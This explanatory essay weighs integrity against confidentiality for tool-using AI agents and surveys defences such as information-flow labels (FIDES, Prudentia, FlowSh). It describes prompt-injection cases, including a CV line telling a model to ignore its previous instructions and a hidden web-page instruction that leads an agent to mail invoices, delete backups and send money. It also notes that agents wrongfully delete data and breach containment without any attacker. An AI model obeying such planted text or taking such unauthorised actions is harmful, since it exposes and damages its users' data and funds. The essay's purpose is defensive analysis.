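# Integrity and confidentiality failures in AI systems that can act

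## The three security properties, and what changes when a model can act

Computer security protects information, and the machines that hold it, from misuse, damage and loss. Laws and textbooks usually divide it into three properties. Confidentiality means information reaches only those allowed to have it. Integrity means nobody and nothing wrongly changes or destroys it. Availability means people can use it when they need it.

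A chatbot built on a language model does little except produce text, so the usual worry is that the text will reveal something it should not. Companies now connect the same kind of model to mailboxes, servers and bank accounts, and many people argue that integrity should therefore come first. This is plausible but not obviously right, because a company can often restore a deleted database from a backup but cannot make a leaked medical record secret again.

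*Personal data breaches* (2025), a leaflet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives everyday examples. An insurance agent opened a spreadsheet he had received by e-mail and found that faulty settings let him see the details of two dozen customers who were not his. This was a failure of confidentiality, because the wrong person could read the data, although nothing in the file had changed. In another case, attackers encrypted much of a hospital's data without taking a copy. This was a failure of availability. The hospital could restore the data from a backup in a few days, but in the meantime it cancelled and postponed operations. *The Age of Integrity*, on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, gives an example of an integrity failure, in which somebody removes the note about an allergy from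 a patient's medical record. The record is still confidential and available, but the change could kill the patient.

### Where deletion belongs

Removing the allergy note alters the record, but it also destroys the note, and authorities disagree on whether destruction violates integrity or availability.

US federal agencies use FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), to rate how much protection a system needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the standard, took its definitions from an act of Congress. A loss of integrity is "the unauthorized modification or destruction of information", while a loss of availability is only a disruption of access or use. Congress has since repealed the section NIST quoted, but its 2014 replacement, the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, keeps destruction under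 integrity.

FIPS 199 treats destruction of information as a loss of integrity, but other sources classify it differently. The EDPB puts destruction of personal data under availability and leaves only alteration under integrity. NIST did the same with deletion a little over two years before FIPS 199. *Underlying Technical Models for Information Technology Security* (Stoneburner, 2001; withdrawn by NIST in 2018) listed unauthorised deletion among the things that availability guards against. NIST's bulletin on the new standard, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004), is inconsistent. It first defines a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification, then a few lines later quotes the full definition, which includes destruction.

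MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, classifies deletion as a threat to availability or integrity depending on the attacker's aim. It labels *Data Destruction* (2019) "Availability" because the attacker wants to interrupt a service. Under *Data Manipulation*, an attacker who deletes data to mislead someone or to hide activity threatens integrity. Classifying by aim works well enough for a catalogue of attackers' techniques, but it works badly for an AI system that removes the wrong folder while tidying up, since there is no attacker and no aim to classify.

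That is one reason to prefer the federal definition. Another is that the same act can count as altering or destroying, depending on which object one considers. Deleting a row from a table destroys the row and alters the table. From here on, unauthorised deletion counts as a loss of integrity, and availability covers outages, lock-outs and delays that leave the data intact.

Whether deletion counts as a loss of integrity or of availability matters little to defenders, because, as Stoneburner noted, the services that provide for availability also provide for integrity. But it matters a great deal when counting incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of AI systems that caused harm by acting, and found 72 cases outside tests and demonstrations. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, against 10 of data disclosure. Under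 the federal definition, then, integrity failures outnumber leaks by at least three to one in this collection. Under the EDPB's, the deletions count as availability failures instead. Integrity failures could then outnumber leaks only through the 30 cases that were neither data loss nor disclosure, and ten of those were containment breaches, in which a system got out of the limits its operators had set.

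### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The systems in that collection are agents. Wang and colleagues define an agent as a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and then acts on what they return. Some agents write software and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system. Others handle a person's mail or sign transfers of money from a digital wallet. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other cyber agencies, lists an agent's parts as a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

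The model produces only text and has no direct access to the mailbox. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a message and the address to send it to. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then produces its next request. The test agents that Wang and colleagues built run on a loop of this kind. Each starts with a general instruction, the user's task and a description of the tools. It issues one action per turn and stops when it declares the task done or reaches a turn limit, which ranges from 10 to 26 depending on the simulation.

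Some tool calls only read data, such as opening a file, while others change state, such as deleting a file, sending a message or moving money. A state-changing call that the user or owner did not authorise, or would not have approved, is a wrongful action. Wrongful actions can happen without an attacker, and 62 of the 72 real-world cases did not involve one.

Attackers can exploit a model because everything reaches it as one run of text. Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. *A Lifecycle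 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this kind of attack indirect because the attacker leaves text where the application will later pick it up. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile text into the system.

SQL injection, a weakness in databases, looks very similar. Text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models may never get such a fix, because a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and only predicts the next one. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking a passage as data or by training the model to give priority to its proper instructions.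 David C advises assuming that some attacks will still succeed and limiting what the system can do when that happens.

### One planted sentence, two systems

Suppose a bakery owner wants a summary of a flour supplier's web page. Someone has hidden an instruction on the page, in white text on a white background, to send the last ten invoices to an address given below it, delete the backup folder and pay the open balance of 900 euros.

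The baker might paste the page's text into a chatbot without tools. The model may well ignore the planted sentence, as current models often do. If the model follows it, the reply might falsely state that the invoices are on their way or advise the baker to pay 900 euros. The chatbot cannot send or pay anything itself, so the advice does damage only if the baker believes it and acts on it. The chatbot also has no invoices to reveal unless the baker pasted them in too, and only the baker reads the reply.

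However, some chat programs load images from web addresses in the model's reply. An address can carry data to whoever runs the server behind it, so an interface of this sort in effect gives the chatbot one tool. Wang and colleagues describe four injection exploits that depended on such an interface.

Suppose an agent runs the same errand with a mailbox, a shell and a payment tool. When it fetches the page, the planted sentence joins the baker's request in the text the model works from. If the model follows the sentence, its next call searches the mailbox for invoices. Nothing has left the bakery yet, but another call emails the invoices to a stranger in the baker's name, a shell command deletes the backup folder, and a payment request transfers the 900 euros. None of this involves a break-in, because the mail server, the operating system and the bank each receive a valid request from an account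 authorized to make it.

| What can fail | Chatbot without tools | Agent with mailbox, shell and payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The reply repeats something from the conversation, or the operator's hidden instructions. Normally only the user sees it. | Invoices, other mail, files and stored passwords go to a stranger. |
| Integrity | The summary is false or contains bad advice. Nothing outside the conversation changes. | The agent deletes or alters files, writes to people in the owner's name, pays the wrong party or installs hostile software. |
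| Availability | The user gets no usable answer. | The agent stops a server, locks the owner out of an account or uses up a paid service in an endless loop. |

The hostile software in the table is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of phishing emails with hidden prompts that make a mail-monitoring agent download malware. More generally, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang state that the same string can be harmless in a chatbot isolated from other systems but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. According to David C, the damage is at most what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

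The agent's column is worse in every row, including confidentiality. An agent can fetch things that the user never pasted into a chat, and it can send them to someone other than the user. The ability to act therefore makes wrongful changes possible on a large scale and leaks much worse. Concluding that integrity comes first because models can now act would require some further fact about causes, damage or repair, which an example like this one does not provide.

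It can also be hard to tell which property failed, as with the mailed invoices. The baker lost confidentiality, but the agent also followed a stranger's instructions. Stoneburner's definition of integrity covers that, because it includes the integrity of a system as well as of data, and a system has integrity when it performs its intended function "free from unauthorized manipulation". The essay on Schneier on Security defines integrity even more broadly, so that any attack that manipulates a model's input or output violates it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead list "agency control", which means keeping the model within the user's intent and its own privileges, as an objective separate from integrity.

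It is more useful to define integrity failures as wrongful actions or wrongful changes to data, and to classify each breach by its result. The deleted folder and the payment are then integrity failures, while the mailed invoices are a leak caused by a wrongful action. A broader definition that included manipulated inputs would make every prompt injection an integrity failure, even one that only leaked data, and would give a company little help in deciding what to protect.

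### What "integrity outranks confidentiality" can mean

According to the essay on Schneier on Security, "If you're building an AI system, integrity is your biggest security problem". People who agree can mean at least three different things, and they do not always say which.

They may mean that wrongful changes lead to leaks more often than leaks lead to wrongful changes, so protecting integrity also protects secrets. The bakery fits this, since the planted instruction came before the loss of the invoices. Stoneburner, however, described each property as depending on the other. Once somebody has tampered with a system, its owner can no longer trust the mechanisms that keep its secrets, and once an administrator's password leaks, whoever holds it can probably get round the mechanisms that prevent tampering. Both were true long before there were agents. The causal claim needs evidence that,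 in agents, one direction is more common than the other or harder to block, and a handful of cases like the bakery cannot provide it.

A different claim is that wrongful changes cause more realized harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered rather than harm that researchers showed to be possible. The 32 data losses against 10 disclosures weakly support this claim. A count of incidents does not measure how bad each one was, and leaks are probably under-reported because an owner notices a missing database sooner than a copied one.

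The last claim, that a wrongful change is harder to undo than a leak, looks like the weakest at face value. Stoneburner wrote that "Once lost, confidentiality cannot be restored", and so left detection and recovery out of the services that protect it. There are many tools for restoring integrity, and Schneier on Security gives the undo button and the reboot as examples. Even deleted files can sometimes be restored. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the common delete commands often remove only the pointer to a file, and a forensic specialist can still recover the contents if nothing has overwritten them. But the bakery's agent deleted the backups, and not every payment can be recovered. Some leaks are also close to reversible. The insurance agent reported the faulty spreadsheet, deleted it and confirmed the deletion in writing, and the EDPB expects that the customers will probably feel no effect.

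A single case can support one of these claims and count against another. The hospital could recover its data within days, but the EDPB still saw a high risk because restoring a file does not undo a patient's missed operation. The same would be true if an agent had deleted the files. A leaked password is nearly the reverse. The leak itself harms nobody, and the owner can make the password useless in a minute by changing it, but until then the leak can lead to every wrongful change on the system. The stranger's copy of the baker's invoices cannot be retrieved, but it may never do any harm.

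The claims also lead to different spending priorities. Someone who accepts the causal claim would first fund checks on instructions and tool calls, and would expect fewer leaks as a result. Someone who accepts the harm claim would fund protection for whatever agents wreck most often, even if that protects no secrets. Someone concerned about repair would require a person's approval before any irreversible step, whichever security property is at stake, and such steps include sending a file to a stranger as well as deleting the only copy.

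## How the ranking has shifted, from military computers to AI agents

Security specialists have never agreed on how to rank the three properties. The ranking has changed with what people used computers for, and some specialists argued well before AI agents existed that secrecy should no longer come first.

### From state secrets to company accounts

In the 1970s and 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted computers that could hold classified documents. Its policy was to prevent unauthorized disclosure or declassification. Officials labelled each document with a level of secrecy and investigated each person before granting access. Researchers spent 15 to 20 years working out how a computer could enforce the same scheme. Bell and LaPadula's formal rules for secrecy and Biba's for integrity date from this period. The department set out its criteria for trusted computers in what specialists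 call the Orange Book.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that business needed a different security policy from the military's. They wrote that data integrity is the primary concern for the computing that runs a business and controls its assets. A clerk who secretly changes the ledger is more dangerous to a company than one who reads an invoice meant for someone else, which the company can usually survive. The paper led to a workshop of 38 specialists that October, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted it with the discussion in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

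Their model is based on well-formed transactions and separation of duty. In a well-formed transaction, a user changes data only through an approved program. The program takes the data from one valid state to another, and either finishes completely or changes nothing. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a bookkeeper who pays a supplier 900 euros records the sum once against the bank account and once against the supplier's, and the books will not balance if the two entries differ. The program must also check any outside input and either reject it or turn it into valid data. Every change goes into a log that nobody can alter. A separate procedure periodically checks everything, as a company does when it balances its books and counts its stock each year.

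Separation of duty means that no one can complete a transaction alone. When a company buys something, one employee requests it, another places the order, a third records the delivery and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee who invents a supplier then needs accomplices to get it paid. The division also catches honest mistakes. The most basic rule of separation of duty is that whoever writes a program may not run it.

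Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on the paper, gives the goal as ensuring that no user, "even if authorized", can change data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounts. The phrase "even if authorized" fits agents better than anything in the military policy, because an agent's wrongful actions often come from an account that is authorized to act. An agent with a shell can issue almost any command, which is about as far from a well-formed transaction as a system can get. A payment tool that accepts only known suppliers, and only amounts that match an open order, comes much closer.

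Separation of duty is harder to apply to agents. In their reply to the workshop, which Katzke and Ruthberg also printed, Clark and Wilson conceded that a computer cannot easily determine whether two accounts belong to the same person. Similarly, if one agent requests payments and another approves them, but both run on the same model and read the same supplier's web page, one sentence planted on that page may compromise both.

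The workshop's participants came to see the two approaches as compatible, with the Orange Book covering the operating system and Clark and Wilson's rules covering the application running on it. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), an organisation's information security programme still typically puts confidentiality first, integrity second and availability third.

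### Machines that move things

NIST wrote that guide for the computers that run refineries, railways and power plants. For these systems, the order of priority is safety, availability, integrity and then confidentiality. Operators of a continuous process have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and they often cannot reboot a faulty component as an office would. NIST also rules out any security measure that impairs safety. For example, locking a user out after several wrong passwords may be sensible on a payroll system but dangerous on a control panel in an emergency.

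This order conflicts with the argument that computers that act must put integrity first, since engineers who have run such computers for decades rank it third. Part of the conflict is about terms. Safety in a refinery depends on true sensor readings and correct commands, and a security specialist would call much of that integrity. The high ranking of availability is a real difference, though. Stopping a refinery suddenly can be dangerous, whereas a company can usually pause an email-answering agent with little disruption. The case for putting integrity above availability is therefore much stronger where stopping is safe.

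Schneier made a similar argument about connected devices long before he made it about agents. In *Integrity and Availability Threats* (Schneier on Security, 2016), he wrote that someone who eavesdrops on driverless cars learns where they are going, but someone who feeds them false information may make them crash. Later that year, in *Real-World Security and the Internet of Things* (Schneier on Security), he wrote that such devices had given the internet "hands and feet". At a 2017 conference, which AIwire covered in *Fending off AI Armageddon*, he said that a hacker who steals a patient's blood type from medical records violates the patient's privacy, while one who changes it could ruin the next transfusion.

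In those years Schneier ranked both integrity and availability above confidentiality. A burglar who opens a smart lock has broken its integrity, and an owner who cannot open the front door has lost availability. He thought both were worse than an eavesdropper learning who is home. According to him, the US Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency had told Congress much the same in 2015.

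The examples are persuasive partly because each one pairs a mild leak with a dangerous change. A leaked blood type, for instance, hurts hardly anyone. The ranking would reverse if the comparison were between a leaked psychiatric history, which can lead to someone losing a job, and a misspelt address in the same file.

### The chatbot that showed other people's chats

Chatbots revived the worry about secrecy. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories. OpenAI took the service offline for nearly ten hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explained that the same bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, e-mail addresses, payment addresses and the last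 four digits of credit cards.

The leak came from the way OpenAI's server retrieved stored user information, not from the language model. To avoid querying its main database for every request, OpenAI kept copies of this information in a fast temporary store, which the server reached through a shared pool of connections. Each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed behind, and the next request on that connection could pick it up, even if it came from another user. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover answer matched the expected data type, so the server treated it as valid and showed it to the wrong person. At one o'clock that morning, OpenAI had made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

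OpenAI also could not restore a few hours of chat history, so a single bug affected all three properties, but the disclosure was what alarmed people.

### Schneier's case for agents

By 2025 Schneier had moved integrity to the top of the ranking on its own. He and Davi Ottenheimer present this as the next stage in the history of the web in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security. In the 1990s organisations rushed to put information online and cared most about availability. Confidentiality became the priority when online shops and social media began to hold personal data. They argue that a web full of agents will need integrity most. Schneier (2026), in *Integrity in a World of AI*, calls integrity the most elusive of the three properties and now the most important. The three-stage history is slightly too simple, since Clark and Wilson found businesses putting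 integrity first before the web existed.

Both men also have a commercial interest. They work for Inrupt, as Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025) shows, and they recommend Solid in their essays, the technology for personal data stores on which Inrupt builds. This may explain why they tie integrity so closely to a decentralised web. Their argument about agents does not depend on Solid, so the commercial interest is no reason to reject it.

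In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) argues that an adversary would most like to manipulate an AI system's output, will try to eavesdrop if that fails, and will try to disrupt the system if neither works. He writes that most modern attacks on AI are attacks on integrity, such as prompt injection and stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars. He gives no count to support "most", and he assumes the attackers' order of preference. A thief who wants customer records, for example, would manipulate the output only as a way of getting them.

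Such attacks work because a model cannot reliably separate data from commands, the weakness that David C described. Schneier and Barath Raghavan reject the obvious repairs in an October 2025 essay among Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "integrity"*. They argue that if developers put markers around untrusted text, attackers will include the same markers in their own text, and if developers rank some instructions above others, attackers will claim the higher rank. They also argue that adding a separate model doubles the attack surface.

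Schneier and Raghavan compare an AI agent to a fighter pilot, who repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. A pilot's enemy tries to go through this loop faster, whereas an agent's attacker can write what the agent observes. A planted instruction can also stay in the agent's stored history and affect later rounds. They conclude that designers can make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

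That may be too gloomy for agents with narrow jobs. An August 2025 post on Schneier on Security describes agents that look after a company's servers by reading logs and performance measurements. Researchers fed them false readings and got them to make harmful repairs, such as replacing software with an older, vulnerable version. The researchers also built a filter that relies on the regular structure of such data, which a mailbox lacks because anyone can write anything to it. In their experiments, the filter reliably blocked the attacks and did not affect the agents' normal performance.

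The last part of the argument concerns consequences. In March 2026, Schneier told the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, that "when computers have write access to the world, correctness is paramount." Write access is permission to change a file as well as read it. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports his examples, in which a car without integrity gets the wrong braking distance and a power grid without it gets the wrong response. He also repeated the causal claim, saying that no company should let AI access its sensitive data without integrity.

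The argument depends mostly on the point about write access, which is a reason to worry about confidentiality as well as integrity. An agent with write access to the world can also leak, like the one that mailed the baker's invoices. In Schneier and Raghavan's example of an attack on agents, the attacker is after every secret key the agents hold. The example supports the view that manipulation leads to leaks, but it doesn't help show that wrongful changes do more harm than leaks, because the harm in it is a leak.

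### Four kinds of integrity

The strength of the argument also depends on how integrity is defined. Ottenheimer and Schneier name four kinds of integrity in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, on Schneier on Security, and give an example of each. The right-hand column below sorts their examples by result, using a narrow definition under which an outage that leaves the data intact is a loss of availability, not integrity.

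| Kind | What it requires | Their example | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data entering the system is genuine and of good quality. | One mistaken command set off Facebook's global outage in 2021. | Availability |
| Processing | The system turns inputs into outputs correctly. | A control-room process failed to refresh, leading to the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada, which affected 55 million people. | Availability |
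| Storage | Information stays correct in storage and in transit. | A corrupted database file forced the US aviation regulator to halt all departing flights in 2023. | Integrity, then availability |
| Contextual | Information flows only in ways that suit its setting. | A smart speaker listens to family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles. | Confidentiality |

Only the corrupted file is a clear loss of integrity in the narrow sense. Contextual integrity is hard to tell apart from confidentiality. In August 2026 Schneier posted two papers about it on his blog, Schneier on Security, and both deal with models that disclose personal information where they should not, which most people would call a leak. One of the papers introduces CIMemories, a test that gives a model an invented user profile with more than 100 personal attributes, then sets it tasks for which only some of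 those attributes are appropriate. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of attributes that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%.

### Does integrity win by definition?

The essay on the four kinds lists ten integrity failures, six of which involved no attacker. One of these is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's was written for newton-seconds. Another is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. The list also includes the ChatGPT leak, as a failure of storage integrity.

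A definition this wide would cover almost all software failures. If a leak counts as an integrity failure whenever a bug caused it, integrity will rank first in almost any tally, and the claim that "integrity is your biggest security problem" is close to a tautology.

Schneier openly uses "integrity" in a broad sense. In *AI and Trust*, he calls preventing tampering "the traditional security angle" and writes that integrity is much more than that. At the RSA Conference, he asked whether the CrowdStrike failure was a cyber incident, since nobody had acted maliciously, and answered that failures which cause widespread harm are security failures. The broad meaning is older than the current debate. Clark and Wilson wanted records to match the real world and worried about errors as well as fraud, and the report that Katzke and Ruthberg edited notes that integrity had several definitions.

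He is right to drop the requirement of an attacker for agents, because a company whose agent has wiped a server needs the server restored whether or not anyone meant harm. But dropping that requirement does not mean that leaks must count as integrity failures.

Calling the ChatGPT leak an integrity failure is harder to defend, though the claim has some merit. Ottenheimer and Schneier note that users could not prove that the strange conversations were not theirs. The federal definition that NIST quotes does place authenticity and non-repudiation, roughly the ability to show who really wrote or did something, under integrity. *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, a post on Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, had raised the same worry at the time, with the example of police coming to a user's door with such a chat log. The post treated the event as a privacy violation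 but also raised the possibility that ChatGPT had made the histories up, in which case only integrity would have failed. OpenAI's explanation ruled this out, because the data belonged to real users.

The case does support the causal claim. Among its repairs, OpenAI added checks that data returned from the temporary store belongs to the user who requested it. These correctness checks prevent leaks. Still, the people whose details may have appeared on strangers' screens lost confidentiality. Recording the case only as an integrity failure hides that loss, and the case is then not fair evidence that integrity matters more.

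### An archive and a trading agent

Even on a narrow definition, the right order of the three properties depends on the setting. Schneier and Ottenheimer accept this in their Web 3.0 essay on Schneier on Security, where they write that all three are important, "but to different degrees in different contexts".

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to find files for researchers in an archive of former patients' records. Doctors don't use the archive to treat anyone, and the hospital keeps a second copy elsewhere. A wrongly altered file might spoil a study, but staff could correct it from the copy. A stranger who got hold of the files would learn thousands of people's diagnoses. Confidentiality should therefore come first for the archive, although the same hospital might well put integrity first for the records doctors use on the wards.

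For an agent that buys and sells shares, integrity matters more than confidentiality. A mistaken order can lose money within seconds, while a list of last month's trades may be worth little to an outsider. The large exception is the password or key that lets the agent trade, which has to stay secret because a thief who has it can place orders too.

Schneier could reply that companies are building agents to get things done, so a growing share of systems will resemble the trading agent rather than the archive. That seems likely and is probably the best defence of his ranking as a forecast, but it doesn't help the hospital decide what to do about its archive.

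He could also say that the archive needs integrity first, because anyone who can insert a sentence into a record the agent reads may be able to make the agent send files out. The hospital would then protect its patients' secrets by protecting the agent's instructions. That is a fair point, but the hospital could instead give the agent no way to send anything to an outsider, which protects the files even when the model follows the planted sentence.

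## How data-flow rules connect wrongful actions and leaks

The hospital can leave its agent with no way to send files out only if the agent never has to send any. Most agents have to send something, so their owners need rules about where data may go and which data may influence what the agent does. Computer scientists worked out both kinds of rule for military computers decades ago, and researchers have recently adapted them to agents. The rules also help with the causal claim, because they show fairly precisely when protecting integrity also protects secrets.

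### Secrecy rules and their mirror image

Bell and LaPadula's rules give every document and every program a level of secrecy. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* sums them up as "No read up, no write down." A program cleared for secret documents may not read top-secret ones. It also may not write to a public file, because the program could copy a secret there.

Biba kept this structure but replaced secrecy with integrity, meaning how far one can trust a program or a piece of data, and reversed the inequalities. In the table, s is the secrecy level and i is the integrity level.

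| | Bell and LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Program p may read document d only if | s(d) ≤ s(p) | i(p) ≤ i(d) |
| Program p may write to document d only if | s(p) ≤ s(d) | i(d) ≤ i(p) |

Under Biba's rules, a payroll program may not read a file that anyone on the internet can edit, since bad data could cause errors, and a downloaded game may not write to the payroll. A Purdue University lecture on Biba gives a third rule, that a program may start another program only if the other's integrity level is no higher than its own. Otherwise the game could use the payroll program to change the payroll.

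Mathematically, Biba's scheme is Bell and LaPadula's with the directions reversed, as Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes from Colorado State University. If a system used a single label for both, a program could read or write only documents at exactly its own level, because each scheme forbids what the other allows between levels, and no information could move from one level to another. Ray's solution is to give everything two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for trust. Secrecy and trust vary separately, as in the Purdue lecture's example of information collected by a spy, which can be highly sensitive and also unreliable.

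Biba's strict reading rule would be useless for an agent that handles mail, since the agent could never open a message from a stranger. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything. After program p reads document d, its integrity level becomes the lower of the two levels, min[i(p), i(d)], so it is trusted no more than the least trustworthy document it has read. The rules for writing and for starting other programs still apply, so the program can do less as its level falls.

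This applies well to an agent's context window, the text the model works from. Because the model can't reliably separate data from commands, it is safest to assume that one email from a stranger makes the whole context as untrustworthy as the email. Biba's third rule then stops the agent from calling a powerful tool, such as one that makes payments. An agent without such rules resembles a program under another of Biba's policies, the ring policy, which lets the program read anything and keep its integrity level because someone trusts it to process its inputs correctly. Prompt injection is a good reason not to trust a language model to do that.

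The low-water mark doesn't protect against errors that originate in the program itself. According to the Purdue lecture, a program "cannot leak a piece of confidential information without reading it", but it can produce bad data without having read any. The secrecy rules therefore work even on an untrusted program, while the integrity rules depend on the program not going wrong by itself. A language model, for example, can delete the wrong folder after reading only trusted text.

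### Labels for an agent's data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies both kinds of rule to agents. In information-flow control, software around the model labels data by source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call. Planted text may fool the model, but it can't override the check, which is ordinary software.

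In FIDES a label has two parts. One is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted. The other is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are only those who may read both:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where T ⊔ T = T and anything combined with U gives U.

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can trace precisely which passages influenced the output.

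Costa and colleagues then set two basic policies:

- **Trust check.** A consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, goes ahead only if the context that produced it and the details it contains are trusted.
- **Secrecy check.** A call that sends data goes ahead only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

### An invoice and a file

Suppose the baker asks an agent to read the morning's mail, pay the flour mill's invoice and forward the September accounts to the accountant. The invoice email also contains a planted instruction to send the accounts to a stranger. The baker and the accountant may read the accounts. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, so the mill and the baker may read the invoice email. Suppose also that passing either check is enough to send an email, as in Costa and colleagues' tests.

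| Step | Label of the context afterwards | What the checks do |
|---|---|---|
| The baker makes the request | T, anyone | Nothing to check |
| Agent reads the email | U, {baker, mill} | Let it read |
| Agent tries to pay 900 euros | No change | The trust check blocks the payment |
| Agent reads the accounts | U, {baker} | Let it read |
| Agent tries to send the accounts to the stranger | No change | Both checks fail, so the email stays unsent |
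| Agent tries to forward the accounts to the accountant | No change | Both checks fail again |

The agent sends nothing to the stranger, but it also can't send anything to the mill or the accountant. The last step fails because the agent's context now contains both the accounts and the mill's email, and the accountant is allowed to read only the accounts. A single email has left the agent unable to do most of its work for the rest of the morning.

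FIDES avoids much of this by keeping such data out of the context. It stores the email in a variable, and the model that chooses the tool calls receives only the variable's name, not the planted sentence. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and answer questions about it. Its answers go into further variables that carry the email's label. The accounts stay in a separate variable, still labelled for the baker and the accountant. The main context remains trusted, so the agent can pass the accounts to the accountant without opening them.

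The payment is a harder case because the decision to pay came from the baker, but the account number came from the email. A fraudster can forge an invoice without planting any instruction. The full trust check also covers the account number, so it would stop the payment until somebody approved it. In the tests, however, Costa and colleagues used a looser version that checked only the decision to call the payment tool, not the payment details, so a forged account number would pass. Limiting the payment tool to known suppliers would prevent this.

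Some tasks also require the main model to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose its next step. Costa and colleagues suggest letting it see only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker may be able to falsify the answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated everyday tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the model and no checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES without checks carried out 21, since nothing stopped the agent from opening a variable and continuing. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any.

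AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, and Costa and colleagues reached that zero by removing such cases after inspecting them by hand. Some were attacks that the checks had blocked, or messages that the policies allowed. Others changed the wording of a text but not what the agent did. Leaving these out is fair in a test of tool calls, but a falsified summary is still an integrity failure for the person who relies on it.

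The price was high. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent, with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings falls from about 84% to 50%. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the trust check is designed to prevent. The travel result instead comes from GPT-4o's trouble with FIDES's variables. The checks hardly affected the ordinary agent there, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches the wrong person. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41%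 with GPT-4o.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reasonably argue that such comparisons are unfair to the checks. Letting an unprotected agent make payments unsupervised would be unwise, so the realistic alternative is an agent that asks a person to approve every consequential call. Compared with that agent, the checks reduce the number of approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. With nobody available to approve calls, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES 50.1%. The paper's own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%, largely because it gives the model information about the labels and policies, so the model can take them into account when planning.

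Prudentia also lets the user endorse a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trustworthy for the rest of the task. If an email contains a to-do list with ten jobs, the user can endorse the list once instead of approving ten calls. Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar waiver for secrecy but decided against it, because whether private data may go out depends too much on the situation. The user therefore has to approve each disclosure separately.

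Those tests used models that are now old. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.2 Sol and addressed the shell. Labels are hardest to apply there because a single command can start other programs and touch files it doesn't name. FlowSh runs each command in an isolated environment, records which files and web addresses it actually uses, and combines their labels. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and can discard them if they fail the check. Internet requests have to pass the check before they leave, because nobody can take back what a server has already received. Even a request that only fetches a page counts as sending data, since the address itself can contain data.

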